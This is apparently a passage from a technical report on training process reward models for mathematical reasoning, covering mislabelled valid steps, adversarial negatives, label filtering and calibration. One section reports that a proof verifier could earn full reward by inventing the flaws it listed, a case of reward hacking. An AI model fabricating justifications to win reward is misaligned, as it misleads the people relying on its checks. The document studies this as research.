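Suppose the developer trains on the 760 negatives harvested in one round and 760 correct steps. Of the 1,045 valid steps in this set, 285 are labelled wrong, so even a scorer that could tell valid steps from wrong ones perfectly would fit the labels best by giving each valid step a score of 0.73. That is above a threshold of 0.5, but the product of ten such scores is 0.04. Label mistakes that fall mostly on one kind of step could push the scores for that kind below the threshold.

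### Rollouts that fail from a valid step

Monte Carlo estimation, the usual automatic method of labelling steps, has a language model try to finish the solution from each step. Each attempt is called a rollout. Some developers label a step correct if at least one rollout reaches the right answer, and others require more than half. Under either rule, a valid step is labelled as an error when the model can't finish the problem from there. The table gives the calculated chance of this mislabelling with eight independent rollouts.

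| Chance that one rollout succeeds (%) | Mislabelled if one success is enough (%) | Mislabelled if more than half must succeed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.01 | 19 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 64 |
| 30 | 6 | 94 |
| 10 | 43 | 99.96 |

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ReARTeR*, used the stricter rule to train a step scorer for a system that answers questions by looking up documents. They found that steps on difficult questions often got a Monte Carlo score of zero.

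Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, used four models to relabel the human-checked solutions in ProcessBench and studied where the labelling mistakes occurred. When a model placed the first error too early, and so flagged a valid step, it was usually on a question that the model rarely solved. Models also placed the first error too late, because they sometimes corrected a wrong step and still reached the right answer.

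The most direct measurement comes from *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which compared Monte Carlo labels from seven Qwen models with human labels on part of the PRM800K test set. Even under a lenient rule that counts a step as correct if at least one completion from it succeeds, the labels matched the human ones on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. Larger models did no better, and the 32-billion-parameter model reached 63.1%.

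Xie and colleagues don't report how many valid steps got a negative label, but their accuracy and F1 figures put limits on the number. They tested a correction that can only change labels from correct to incorrect, and it raised both accuracy and F1 for every model. Calculating back from the two figures shows that both could rise only if F1 measures how well the labels identify wrong steps. Accuracy and F1 together then determine how many labels of each kind were right. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which labelled their training data, 32% of all steps were valid and labelled correct, and 34% were wrong and labelled incorrect.

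If every model labelled the same steps, their combined results imply that between 41% and 55% of the test steps were valid, and that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct marked between 20% and 41% of valid steps as wrong. If these error rates held in the example of 10,000 highly rated steps, about nine in ten harvested negatives would be valid. Error rates may well be lower on easier material, but they would have to be far lower to match the 3% in the example.

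Labelling a step correct after a single successful rollout also produces wrong labels. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that when a step is labelled correct because of very few successful rollouts, those rollouts often succeeded by accident, for example because the model later corrected itself. Such labels have an effect like that of reversed labels in training. Requiring more successful rollouts removes some of them but mislabels more valid steps as errors.

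More rollouts don't help if the program that compares final answers makes the error. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a checker that dropped the exponent when parsing answers such as a². Another, Math-Verify, could still misgrade answers in unusual formats. If every rollout gives the correct answer in a form the checker can't parse, all of them count as failures, and even a valid first step is labelled negative.

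### Comparison with one reference solution

In APRM, Juneja and colleagues automatically compare each rewritten step with the original step from the reference solution instead of using rollouts. The rewrite must be between half and twice as long as the original, and there are limits on how much its wording and meaning can differ. The checker then converts both steps to symbolic expressions where it can and tests whether their difference is zero. It also compares their numerical values at several points and checks for illegal operations, theorems used without their conditions, inconsistent units and symbols that change meaning.

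A valid step need not equal the reference step. Suppose the reference reduces an equation to 2x − 4 = 0 and the rewrite reduces it to x − 2 = 0. Both equations have the same solution, so both steps are valid. But if the checker compares the left-hand sides, the rewrite fails the symbolic check because their difference is x − 2 rather than zero, and it fails the numerical check because their values at x = 0 are −4 and −2.

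The checker presumably labels a step as an error if it fails any one check. Requiring every check to fail would miss most real errors, since a simple miscount doesn't violate a theorem's conditions or mix up units. But if one failure is enough, this valid step is labelled as an error, and other valid alternatives to the reference step can be too. Most of these should be close variants of the reference step because of the limits on wording.

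The generator's reward may make the problem worse, because the generator can easily earn it with a valid step that the checker fails to recognise as valid. Training could therefore steer the generator towards such steps, much as harvesting does. This is an inference from the reward rule. However, the generator outputs that Juneja and colleagues print contain real errors, and APRM's high recall suggests that the problem was not severe.

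For the paper's example of (x⁵ − 1)/(x − 1) at x = 1, the right label depends on whether the question asks for a value or a limit. The checker has a rule against dividing by zero at the point of evaluation, so in either case it will probably flag a solution that cancels x − 1 and then substitutes 1.

Juneja and colleagues combine the two readings by calling the cancellation invalid but the final answer correct, which is true only of the limit. Even on the literal reading, the cancellation is valid for every x except 1, and the mistake is the substitution that follows. Rewording such questions before labelling would be safer than using a rule about division to interpret them.

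### True statements that come too early

PRISM's lookahead negatives, which made up most of its pairs, can also be valid steps. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this but treat every lookahead negative as an invalid continuation.

Lookahead labels later lines of a solution as errors whether or not they follow from the steps so far. Suppose a partial solution has reached x² − 5x + 6 = 0. The later line "x = 2 or x = 3" follows from the equation, and a reader can check it in seconds. A later line that begins "Since k = 4" doesn't follow if nothing has yet established the value of k.

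A scorer trained on both may learn to reject legitimate shortcuts. This is an inference, because Agrawal and colleagues didn't test how PRISM treats correct solutions with routine lines removed. An easy test would be to delete some routine algebra from correct solutions, have a mathematician confirm that they are still valid, and compare how many the scorer accepts before and after retraining.

PRISM's filter probably removes some of the mislabelled shortcuts, since it discards pairs in which the scorer prefers the early step. A more targeted filter would keep an early step as a negative only if a checker found that it doesn't follow from the lines already written. A developer who wants to discourage skipped steps could keep valid early steps as negatives too, but the scores would then measure completeness as well as correctness.

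### Labelling only what the model can solve

Rollouts fail mostly on questions that are too hard for the model, so one remedy is to avoid using that model to label them. Sun and colleagues switch to a stronger model when the first never solves a question. They discard a question if the stronger model also fails every time, or if every attempt succeeds.

Ding and colleagues instead estimate how often the labelling model solves each question. They run rollouts only on its wrong-answer solutions to questions that it usually solves, and use its right-answer solutions to such questions as positives without checking each step. They also replace some labels with fractions. For steps shortly before the first one from which every rollout fails, the label is

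$$\min\left(\frac{\text{success rate from this step}}{\text{success rate on the whole question}},\ 1\right)$$

Dividing a step's success rate by the model's success rate on the whole question is meant to adjust for a weak labelling model. If two of eight rollouts from a step succeed, and the model solves the question half the time, the label is 0.5 instead of 0.25. But if all eight rollouts from a valid step fail, the label is still zero, however hard the question is.

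The fractional labels mainly address wrong steps that the model labelled correct, and they can make the labels of valid steps worse. A valid step with two successes in eight gets a label of 1 under the lenient rule. Its fractional label is 0.5 on the question above, and 0.33 if the model usually solves the question three times in four.

The method raised F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1, and Ding and colleagues put its labelling cost at 6% of the usual. F1 doesn't show how much of that gain came from fewer false rejections. The method also discards wrong-answer solutions to the questions that are hardest for the model, so the scorer gets few labelled errors from difficult problems.

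### Agreement between two labelling methods

Another remedy is consensus filtering, which keeps a label only if two different methods agree on it. Ding and colleagues describe the usual pairing as Monte Carlo estimation and a large language model that checks the solution for errors. The Qwen team used label filtering for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, presented in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025).

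In a comparison by Xie and colleagues, the Qwen scorer passed 90.4% of correct MATH solutions and 85.5% of correct OlympiadBench solutions, while their own scorer, trained on unfiltered Monte Carlo labels, passed 77.8% and 60.1%. But the Qwen scorer had 1.5 million training samples and theirs had 128,000, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from filtering.

Consensus filtering works best when the two methods make different mistakes. The table applies this filtering and two remedies discussed below to the 760 harvested negatives in the opening example. The second labeller also catches 95% of real errors and wrongly flags 3% of valid steps. All the error rates are invented.

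| Treatment of the 760 negatives | Real errors kept | Valid steps left as negatives | Valid share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 475 | 285 | 37.5 |
| Second labeller, independent mistakes | 451 | 9 | 2 |
| Second labeller, repeats half of the false alarms | 451 | 143 | 24 |
| Stated error, which a checker confirms | 428 | 57 | 12 |
| Scorer overrules labels that it disputes | 0 | 0 | – |

If the two labellers make mistakes independently, filtering removes 97% of the mislabelled steps and only 5% of the real errors. If the second labeller repeats half of the first one's false alarms, almost a quarter of the remaining negatives are valid steps. Filtering with a labeller that misses subtle errors would also remove more of the real errors, which the developer was looking for.

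Both methods must be independent of the scorer being trained. By definition, the scorer and the label disagree on every harvested negative, so a filter that required them to agree would discard all of the negatives.

### Letting the scorer revise its labels

Xie and colleagues come close to doing this with noise-aware training. They first apply the earlier correction, in which a language model identifies rollouts that reached the right answer only by fixing the step being labelled and counts them as failures. They then train a scorer on the corrected labels and use it to score every training step. If a step's score differs from its label by more than a threshold, they replace the label with the score, then start another round of training. The threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1.

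The average F1 on ProcessBench for a scorer with 7 billion parameters rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after the first correction and 57.4 after the later rounds. The accuracy on correct solutions is more relevant here:

| Correct solutions passed (%) | 7B: original labels | 7B: full method | 1.5B: original labels | 1.5B: full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.7 | 95.1 | 89.3 | 77.3 |
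| MATH | 77.8 | 79.8 | 76.9 | 68.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 60.1 | 60.5 | 65.9 | 54.8 |
| Omni-MATH | 54.6 | 61.9 | 49.3 | 50.9 |

The larger scorer rejected somewhat fewer correct solutions, but it improved mostly at locating errors, where it gained 20 to 34 points. The smaller scorer rejected many more correct solutions on three of the four sets. Most of that increase came with the first correction, which lowered its accuracy on correct GSM8K solutions from 89.3% to 76.2%.

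The label figures suggest a reason. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, by the same calculation as before, the correction raised the share of steps that were wrong and labelled incorrect from 34% to 41%, but lowered the share that were valid and labelled correct from 32% to 28%. It fixed more labels than it made wrong, but all the labels it made wrong were on valid steps.

Xie and colleagues illustrate the benefit of their method with a subtraction in base 3. One step correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23. A scorer trained on the original labels gave this step 0.40, while the scorer trained with the full method gave it 0.89. However, the printed working has a 1 where the last digit should be 2. A strict marker might object to that, so this is not a clean example of false rejection.

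Noise-aware training would conflict with harvesting. Suppose a harvested error is labelled 0 but still scores 0.93 after the first round of training. The method would change its label to 0.93, and the scorer would keep accepting it. If none of the 760 scores had dropped enough to prevent this, the method would correct 285 wrong labels and corrupt 475 correct ones. The error labels most likely to survive would be those on steps the scorer had already learned to reject.

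Xie and colleagues justify the replacement rule by arguing that few labels are wrong after the first correction, so a strong disagreement probably means a bad label. But in their own test, 31% of the corrected labels still differed from the human labels. A developer combining the two methods could exempt any negative that a separate check has confirmed.

### Requiring an error that a checker can confirm

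An "incorrect" label is hard to check if the labeller gives no reason for it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that lists the problems in a proof before giving it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. They noticed that the verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the problems it listed. They therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. Mathematicians rated some of the verifier's analyses to provide the training data.

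Adding the meta-verifier's rating to the reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier also measured this quality, so the gain may partly reflect the verifier learning to produce analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

Shao and colleagues then used both models to label new proofs:

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of the proof.
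2. The meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports a problem several times, and the analysis counts only if most of these assessments confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed analyses give the lowest score found, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis reports a genuine problem, the proof gets a 1.
5. Any other proof goes to a human expert or out of the dataset.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figures for the level of agreement or the share of proofs they discarded.

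The procedure labels whole proofs, so using it on harvested steps is an extrapolation, but the same reasoning applies. If a checker confirms 90% of real errors and 20% of invented ones, as the table above assumes, keeping only the steps with a confirmed error cuts the valid share of the harvest from 37.5% to 12%. The developer can send the rest to a person or leave them out.

Running many analyses can bring the problem back, because each one could report a false error that passes the check. If each analysis of a valid proof has a 1% chance of producing a false problem that the meta-verifier confirms, then across 64 independent analyses the chance of at least one is 47%, and of at least two is 13%. The number of confirmations required to reject a proof should therefore rise with the number of analyses.

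Having a meta-verifier confirm reported errors also doesn't help when the grading standard is too strict. DeepSeek's scoring guide gives 0.5 to a proof with sound logic but omitted details, so a meta-verifier could correctly confirm that a legitimate shortcut omits something. A developer who wants labels for validity has to ask the checker whether the step is false or doesn't follow, and tell it to ignore missing routine work.

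These checks are practical because they apply only to the harvest, which in the example is 760 steps out of 10,000. A developer who can't check them all can have a mathematician read a random 100. That is enough to estimate the mislabelled share to within about 10 percentage points and decide whether to run another round of harvesting.

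## Why unusual valid steps are hit hardest

Even when every label is correct, each round of harvesting adds new kinds of wrong step to the training data but usually no new kinds of valid step. A valid step that resembles few of the training positives can end up resembling mostly errors, and a scorer that can't tell it from those errors will reject it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, names coverage as the first challenge in building PRM data, because the data has to include varied points at which reasoning may branch, succeed or fail.

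### A standard solution and an unexpected one

Take a group of similar steps that the scorer can't tell apart, and suppose n of them are wrong. If harvesting adds h more wrong steps to the group, the log-odds of its best score fall by

$$\log\left(1+\frac{h}{n}\right)$$

Adding the same number of adversarial negatives lowers the score more for rare kinds of step because they have fewer examples. In a group of 950 valid steps and 50 wrong ones, 20 adversarial negatives lower the score from 0.95 to 0.93. In a group of 19 valid steps and 1 wrong one, they lower it from 0.95 to 0.48.

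Suppose 100 players enter a knockout tournament, and the task is to find the number of matches. The standard solution adds up the matches in each round, with a bye whenever the number of players is odd. The unexpected solution gets the same answer, 99, from the fact that every match eliminates one player and 99 players must be eliminated.

Harvesting could easily turn up errors that resemble the second solution. For example, a wrong solution might give 99 matches for a tournament where players go out only after two defeats, or 132 handshakes for 12 people who each shake 11 hands, which counts every handshake twice. The table lists each step of the two solutions, with invented counts of similar steps in the training data.

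| Step | Similar valid steps | Similar errors before | Harvested errors | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: the first two rounds have 50 and 25 matches | 950 | 50 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Standard: the later rounds have 12, 6, 3, 2 and 1 | 570 | 30 | 40 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Standard: the total is 99 | 1,900 | 100 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Unexpected: each match eliminates exactly one player | 19 | 1 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
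| Unexpected: one player wins, so 99 go out | 190 | 10 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Unexpected: so there are 99 matches | 38 | 2 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the scorer now rejects two of the three steps in the unexpected solution and none in the standard one. The product of the step scores has fallen from 0.86 to 0.16 for the unexpected solution and to 0.74 for the standard one.

Real scorers may do better than this example suggests. A language model is pretrained on many short counting arguments, so it may be able to distinguish the valid tournament argument from the invalid handshake argument. The damage also depends on how the developer collects training steps. The OpenAI team labelled whole solutions up to the first error, so an unusual approach that failed at its sixth step still contributed five unusual positives. APRM's generator only edits reference steps, so its errors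 fall close to textbook reasoning and outside the sparse regions. The coverage argument is strongest for a pipeline that searches widely for errors and keeps only those errors.

### Authorship as a shortcut

APRM may have a different weakness. Juneja and colleagues take the scorer's valid steps from the reference solutions in MATH and its wrong steps from Llama-3.1-8B. A scorer could fit that whole training set by recognising Llama's writing style, without checking any mathematics, and would then reject valid steps written in that style. This risk is inferred from the design of the data, and Juneja and colleagues report no such finding.

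Suppose a scorer can detect only whether a person or a model wrote a step. It trains on 500 valid steps and 500 wrong ones, and a model wrote all the wrong ones. If people wrote all the valid steps, the best score for a model-written step is 0. If a model wrote 100 of the valid steps, the best score is 0.17. It reaches 0.50 only if a model wrote all 500, because authorship then doesn't help distinguish valid steps from wrong ones.

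The evidence suggests that APRM didn't learn the crudest form of this shortcut, which is to treat all model-written text as wrong. A scorer that did so would have had very low recall on PRM800K, where language models wrote the solutions, but APRM had the highest recall of the methods compared. APRM also helped with problems outside mathematics competitions. On SciBench, which covers subjects such as thermodynamics and quantum chemistry, GPT-OSS-120B solved 64.0% of problems with APRM's supervision and 62.3% with ReST-MCTS's.

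The adversarial game also gives some protection. If the scorer relied on style, the generator would earn more reward by writing like a textbook. A fixed set of harvested negatives applies no such pressure. The scorer could still have learned a narrower feature of Llama's edits. A simple check would be to have the generator reword valid steps without changing the mathematics and count how many the scorer rejects.

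Agrawal and colleagues warn that artificial errors can contain superficial artifacts that a scorer can exploit. In their lookahead pairs, both steps come from the same source, so a scorer can't tell them apart by author. PRMBench is more exposed to this problem because GPT-4o wrote its errors into another model's solutions. A scorer could catch some of these errors by detecting the change of author, without identifying what was wrong.

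### Alternative solutions in PRMBench

On PRMBench's 165 alternative correct solutions, the Qwen scorer got 99.7 before PRISM's retraining, and 99.7, 99.6, 99.3 and 98.7 after rounds one to four. This looks like strong evidence that the retraining doesn't especially harm the scoring of unusual reasoning.

The drop is larger than it looks. These cases contain no wrong steps, so the score is probably the F1 for correct steps. Precision is then 100%, and with r for recall

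$$F1=\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

A fall from 99.7 to 98.7 therefore means false rejection rose from 0.6% to 2.6%. If the score is plain accuracy instead, it rose from 0.3% to 1.3%. Either way, the scorer rejected roughly four times as many valid steps. The solutions average 14.1 steps. If rejections were independent, the share of solutions with no rejected step would have fallen from 92% to 69% on the first reading and from 96% to 83% on the second.

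Even so, the scorer remained very accurate on these cases. Human volunteers scored 96.2 on a sample of them, lower than PRISM at its strictest. A scorer can also do worse than PRISM without harvesting. Math-Shepherd, an early scorer trained on automatically estimated labels, scored 86.1.

The bigger problem is that the solutions may not be unusual. Song and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, write new solutions and then removed the incorrect or unreasonable ones. They didn't select for rare methods, and filtering out unreasonable solutions could well have removed the strangest valid arguments. QwQ and the scorer are also both Qwen models, so QwQ's writing may be familiar to the scorer. The questions come from PRM800K, as do PRISM's training pairs. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excluded every scorer trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench comparison because of that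 overlap.

The category shows that PRISM still accepted ordinary solutions from another model, and other results agree. When Song and colleagues had seven scorers each choose among eight QwQ solutions per problem, every scorer picked a correct answer on at least 87.0% of MATH problems, compared with 71.8% for a majority vote. Agrawal and colleagues found that PRISM improved best-of-N selection more for a Llama generator than for the Qwen generator, whose writing was closer to the scorer's training data. If retraining had mainly lowered scores for unfamiliar writing, the Llama gain should have been smaller. But selection depends on how solutions rank against each other, so neither result rules out low scores for unfamiliar solutions.

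PRISM's heavier losses on OlympiadBench fit the coverage argument, since Olympiad solutions more often need an unexpected idea. These solutions are also longer and harder to check, which would also explain the losses.

### Reasoning that doubles back

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a long thinking trace before their final answer, in which they try an approach, doubt it and go back to an earlier point. Most step scorers were trained on tidy solutions. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such scorers handle these traces. Each scorer ranked 59,000 outputs from a Gemini model by average step score. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each scorer's top 1,000 outputs and measured how many problems it solved, including those in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

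| Source of the 1,000 training examples | AIME24 (%) | AIME25 (%) | MATH500 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.7 | 20.0 | 68.4 | 34.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 | 33.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 13.3 | 13.3 | 71.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 26.7 | 20.0 | 73.2 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 33.3 | 26.7 | 77.0 | 39.4 |
| The same 72B scorer, final responses only | 36.7 | 26.7 | 77.8 | 40.9 |
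| Human selection | 33.3 | 33.3 | 78.8 | 41.4 |

Math-Shepherd's choices were worse than random on all four tests. Zou and colleagues conclude that existing PRMs are not ready to score thinking traces, but their results support this more clearly for the weaker scorers. The 72-billion-parameter scorer came close to human selection, and ignoring the traces improved its choices only slightly. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so the gain on AIME24 was a single problem. The experiment also doesn't give a false rejection rate or compare scorers before and after adversarial training.

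In another test, *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) used a reward model to keep promising first steps from reasoning models and discard the rest. This cut inference compute by up to 70% without loss of accuracy, which would be hard to achieve if the reward model regularly discarded good first steps.

Adversarial training that makes a scorer better at flagging circular reasoning may also make it reject honest checking. PRMBench counts circular reasoning as an error and defines it as a path that returns to an earlier step before moving on. A solver that rechecks an equation and then continues fits that definition. PRISM raised the Qwen scorer's result on this category from 55.0 to 66.0, one of its largest gains, but these experiments did not test PRISM on thinking traces.

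Checks that repeat earlier work seem to be common. *First Try Matters* (2025) separates the steps that lead to a model's first candidate answer from the reflection that follows, and disputes the widespread belief that reflection mainly corrects errors. If much of this reflection only confirms the first answer, a scorer that penalises repetition will reject many valid steps.

Genuine corrections can be mislabelled as errors. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) mostly treats reasoning as a sequence in which an error makes every later step wrong, so a step that finds and repairs a sign mistake also counts as wrong. For reasoning that returns to earlier steps, the paper sketches a graph that links each statement to those it depends on. The reasoning contains an error as long as one statement is false or doesn't follow from those it depends on. When a later step removes or replaces that statement,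 the graph becomes correct again. The label correction used by Xie and colleagues also allows a repairing step to receive a positive label.

Zou and colleagues tried to avoid over-penalising exploration when they trained their own scorer. Their step reward combines similarity to the final response, a language model's judgment of the step's logic, and similarity to the previous step. A softmax gives the most weight to the highest score. If a useful digression scored 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, its reward would be 0.62, compared with a plain average of 0.53. The design still lowers the reward for unusual steps, because both similarity scores fall when a trace changes direction or tries an idea that never reaches the final answer.

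### Harvesting valid steps as well

The direct remedy for poor coverage is to add hard positives, meaning valid steps that the scorer tends to reject. A developer can look for them in the same round as the hard negatives:

1. Sample solutions from several models, ask for different methods, and keep the solutions with correct answers.
2. Score every step with the current PRM and take the lowest-scoring ones.
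3. Have a mathematician or a reliable checker confirm that each step follows from the lines before it.
4. Add the confirmed steps as positives, matched by topic and writing style to the new negatives.

PRMBench contains an example of what this search might find. The task is to multiply four factors of the form 1 + cos θ, and one line rewrites two of the cosines with the identity cos(π − a) = −cos a and reorders the factors. The line is correct, but ReasonEval-7B scores it 0.21.

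In the tournament example, adding as many valid steps as harvested errors would raise the score of the unexpected solution's first step from 0.48 to 0.65 and that of its last step from 0.38 to 0.61. It would raise the scores of similar errors by the same amount if the scorer still couldn't distinguish them from the valid steps. Hard positives therefore work best when closely paired with hard negatives, such as the same counting argument applied to single and double elimination, because the scorer then has to learn what makes one of them valid.

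The search for positives doesn't exactly mirror the search for negatives, because a right answer doesn't prove that every step is valid. Suppose 98% of 10,000 steps in right-answer solutions are valid, and the scorer rejects 5% of the valid steps and 60% of the wrong ones. It rejects 490 valid steps and 120 wrong ones. A developer who labelled all 610 as positives would train the scorer to accept 120 errors it had caught. If the scorer later rejected only 1% of the valid steps, more than half of the steps it rejected would be real errors.

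Each of these steps therefore needs a check, and confirming that a step is valid takes more work than confirming that it is wrong, because the checker has to rule out every mistake rather than find one definite mistake. Unfamiliar arguments take even longer to check and need better mathematicians.

Paraphrases are much easier to produce. A language model can reword a known valid step, and a second check can confirm that the meaning hasn't changed. APRM already produces something similar whenever its generator fails to introduce an error, and those outputs could be used as model-written positives. Paraphrases make authorship a less reliable cue but add no new methods, so they do little to address the tournament argument.

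Formal verification is well suited to labeling hard positives. If a proof assistant such as Lean, which automatically checks proofs, accepts a step and the translation into formal language is faithful, the positive label is about as reliable as a label can be. A step that fails the check may still be valid, because the translation may be wrong or the search may have missed a proof. Developers can therefore label steps that pass as positives without labeling those that fail as negatives. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* uses planning problems to get precise step labels. In a formal planning problem, a program can check whether each action is allowed and whether the plan reaches its goal, even if the plan is unusual. It is an open question whether training on such plans would help a scorer accept unusual proofs.

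### A matched test

Like harvesting, benchmarks have tended to add more variety in errors than in valid steps. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) tests scorers across different patterns of reasoning, but *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes its contents as nearly 3,000 flawed solutions in six error patterns. A test of over-rejection needs correct solutions that reason in different ways.

Such a test could use 300 problems, each with a conventional and an unconventional valid solution of similar length. To define "unconventional" without relying on taste, researchers could sample 200 solutions per problem from the models that supplied the training data, have mathematicians sort them by method, and count a valid method as unconventional if it appears in fewer than 5% of them. The same writer should produce both solutions in a pair, and a second writer should reword both, to separate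 the effect of method from that of style.

The researchers would score all the solutions, retrain one copy of the scorer on harvested negatives and another on the same number of ordinary negatives, and score the solutions again with both copies. They would set each scorer's threshold so that it rejects 5% of the conventional solutions. Suppose the original scorer then rejects 8% of the unconventional ones. If the copy trained on harvested negatives also rejects 8%, harvesting has done no special harm to unusual reasoning. If that copy rejects 18% and the other stays near 8%, the coverage argument has strong support. With 300 pairs, the standard error of such a change would be roughly 2 to 3 percentage points, so a 10-point rise would be unlikely to be noise.

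Every unconventional solution also needs a matching version with one real mistake, because otherwise a scorer could pass the test by accepting anything unfamiliar. For the tournament problem, the flawed version would apply the same argument to a double-elimination event and still answer 99.

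## Measuring and repairing calibration

Setting a new threshold for each scorer, as in that matched test, compensates for a general drop in scores. The drop still matters when a developer multiplies the scores, uses them as rewards or uses them to decide how many solutions to sample, because those uses depend on the scores' actual values.

### Three measures on ten steps

Suppose a scorer rates ten steps, eight of them correct, and gives only three different scores.

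| Score | Steps | Correct steps | Real frequency | Frequency minus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | +0.40 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | +0.45 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.10 |

The scorer ranks the steps well. When each valid step is paired with each invalid one, the valid step scores higher in 14.5 of 16 pairs, or 91%, counting ties as half. But at a threshold of 0.5, the scorer rejects three of the eight valid steps.

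A reliability diagram plots the real frequency against the score. A calibrated scorer's points lie on the diagonal, but this scorer's points at 0.6 and 0.3 lie far above it. Real scorers give many different scores, so researchers group steps with similar scores into bins and plot one point per bin.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of steps in each bin:

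$$\text{ECE}=0.5(0.40)+0.4(0.45)+0.1(0.10)=0.39$$

The Brier score, the average squared difference between score and label, comes to 0.237:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{5(0.4)^2+3(0.7)^2+(0.3)^2+(0.1)^2}{10}=0.237$$

A low ECE doesn't prove that a scorer is useful. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) warn in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* that a constant predictor can have an ECE of zero. Here, giving every step a score of 0.8 would do that, because 80% of the steps are correct. Replacing each of the three scores with the fraction of steps with that score that are correct would also bring ECE to zero. The Brier score would be 0.160 for the constant rule and 0.075 for the corrected scores. Miscalibration accounts for 0.162 of the original scores' Brier score of 0.237. The other 0.075 comes from a wrong step sharing a score with three valid ones, and remapping the scores can't remove it.

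### Reading the curve

An over-rejecting scorer has a curve above the diagonal, because its steps are correct more often than their scores suggest. An over-accepting scorer has a curve below it. ECE discards this direction, so a study of over-rejection also needs the signed gap. *SWE-RM* (2025), which concerns reward models for software-engineering agents, defines it for a score α as

$$b(\alpha)=P(\text{correct}\mid \text{score}=\alpha)-\alpha$$

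A positive value means the score is too low. The base-rate offset derived earlier would raise the whole curve, so that steps scored 0.50 would be correct 90% of the time. Convincing negatives can raise some parts of the curve and lower others. In the overlap example, convincing steps scored too low and the others scored too high.

Averaging within a bin can also hide over-rejection. Suppose 100 steps score 0.80. Half come from unconventional solutions and are correct 95% of the time, and half come from standard solutions and are correct 65% of the time. The bin lies exactly on the diagonal, although the unconventional steps score 15 points too low. Testing for over-rejection of unconventional reasoning therefore requires a separate calibration curve for each kind of solution.

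### Where current scorers start

The main evidence on PRM calibration suggests that scores are too high. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested three scorers on solutions from six language models, using MATH500 and 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Each model wrote eight solutions per problem and then continued every partial solution eight times. They used the share of continuations that reached the right answer as the true chance of success.

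The table gives Brier scores for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B before and after the repair that Park and colleagues propose, described below.

| Solutions written by | MATH500: before | MATH500: after | AIME: before | AIME: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.194 | 0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.205 | 0.121 | 0.227 | 0.041 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.154 | 0.127 | 0.330 | 0.073 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.289 | 0.072 |
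| R1-Llama-8B | 0.161 | 0.089 | 0.385 | 0.078 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.148 | 0.083 | 0.414 | 0.069 |

Park and colleagues also report a version of the Brier score that counts only overestimates. It accounts for 71% to 92% of the full Brier score on MATH500 and at least 96% on AIME.

They conclude that overestimation is worse for weak generators and hard problems. The Brier scores support the claim about hard problems for five of the six generators. The claim about weak generators holds on MATH500 within the Llama and Qwen2.5 pairs. On AIME, however, the error is largest for R1-Qwen-7B, which solves 14% of the problems, and smallest for Llama-3.2-1B, which solves 0.4%. Weighting all bins equally reverses that order, with an error of 0.49 for the Llama model and 0.37 for R1-Qwen-7B, probably because the scorer rarely gives the Llama model's steps a high score but is badly wrong when it does.

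These figures measure the chance of eventual success, not whether a step is correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the literature uses "PRM" for models of either. A valid first step on an AIME problem should get a correctness score near 1, but Llama-3.2-1B will almost never solve the problem from there, so the study counts that score as a large overestimate. The results therefore don't establish that PRMs accept too many wrong steps.

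Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate two sources of the error. Let r be the score, q₁ the chance that the model used for labelling finishes the solution correctly, and q₂ the same chance for the model that now writes the solutions:

$$r-q_2=(r-q_1)+(q_1-q_2)$$

A scorer trained on problems with images had errors centred on zero for familiar kinds of problem when the same model supplied the labels and the test continuations. Its scores were too high when a weaker model had to finish the solutions. At least part of the overestimation therefore comes from the change of solver rather than from leniency in the scorer.

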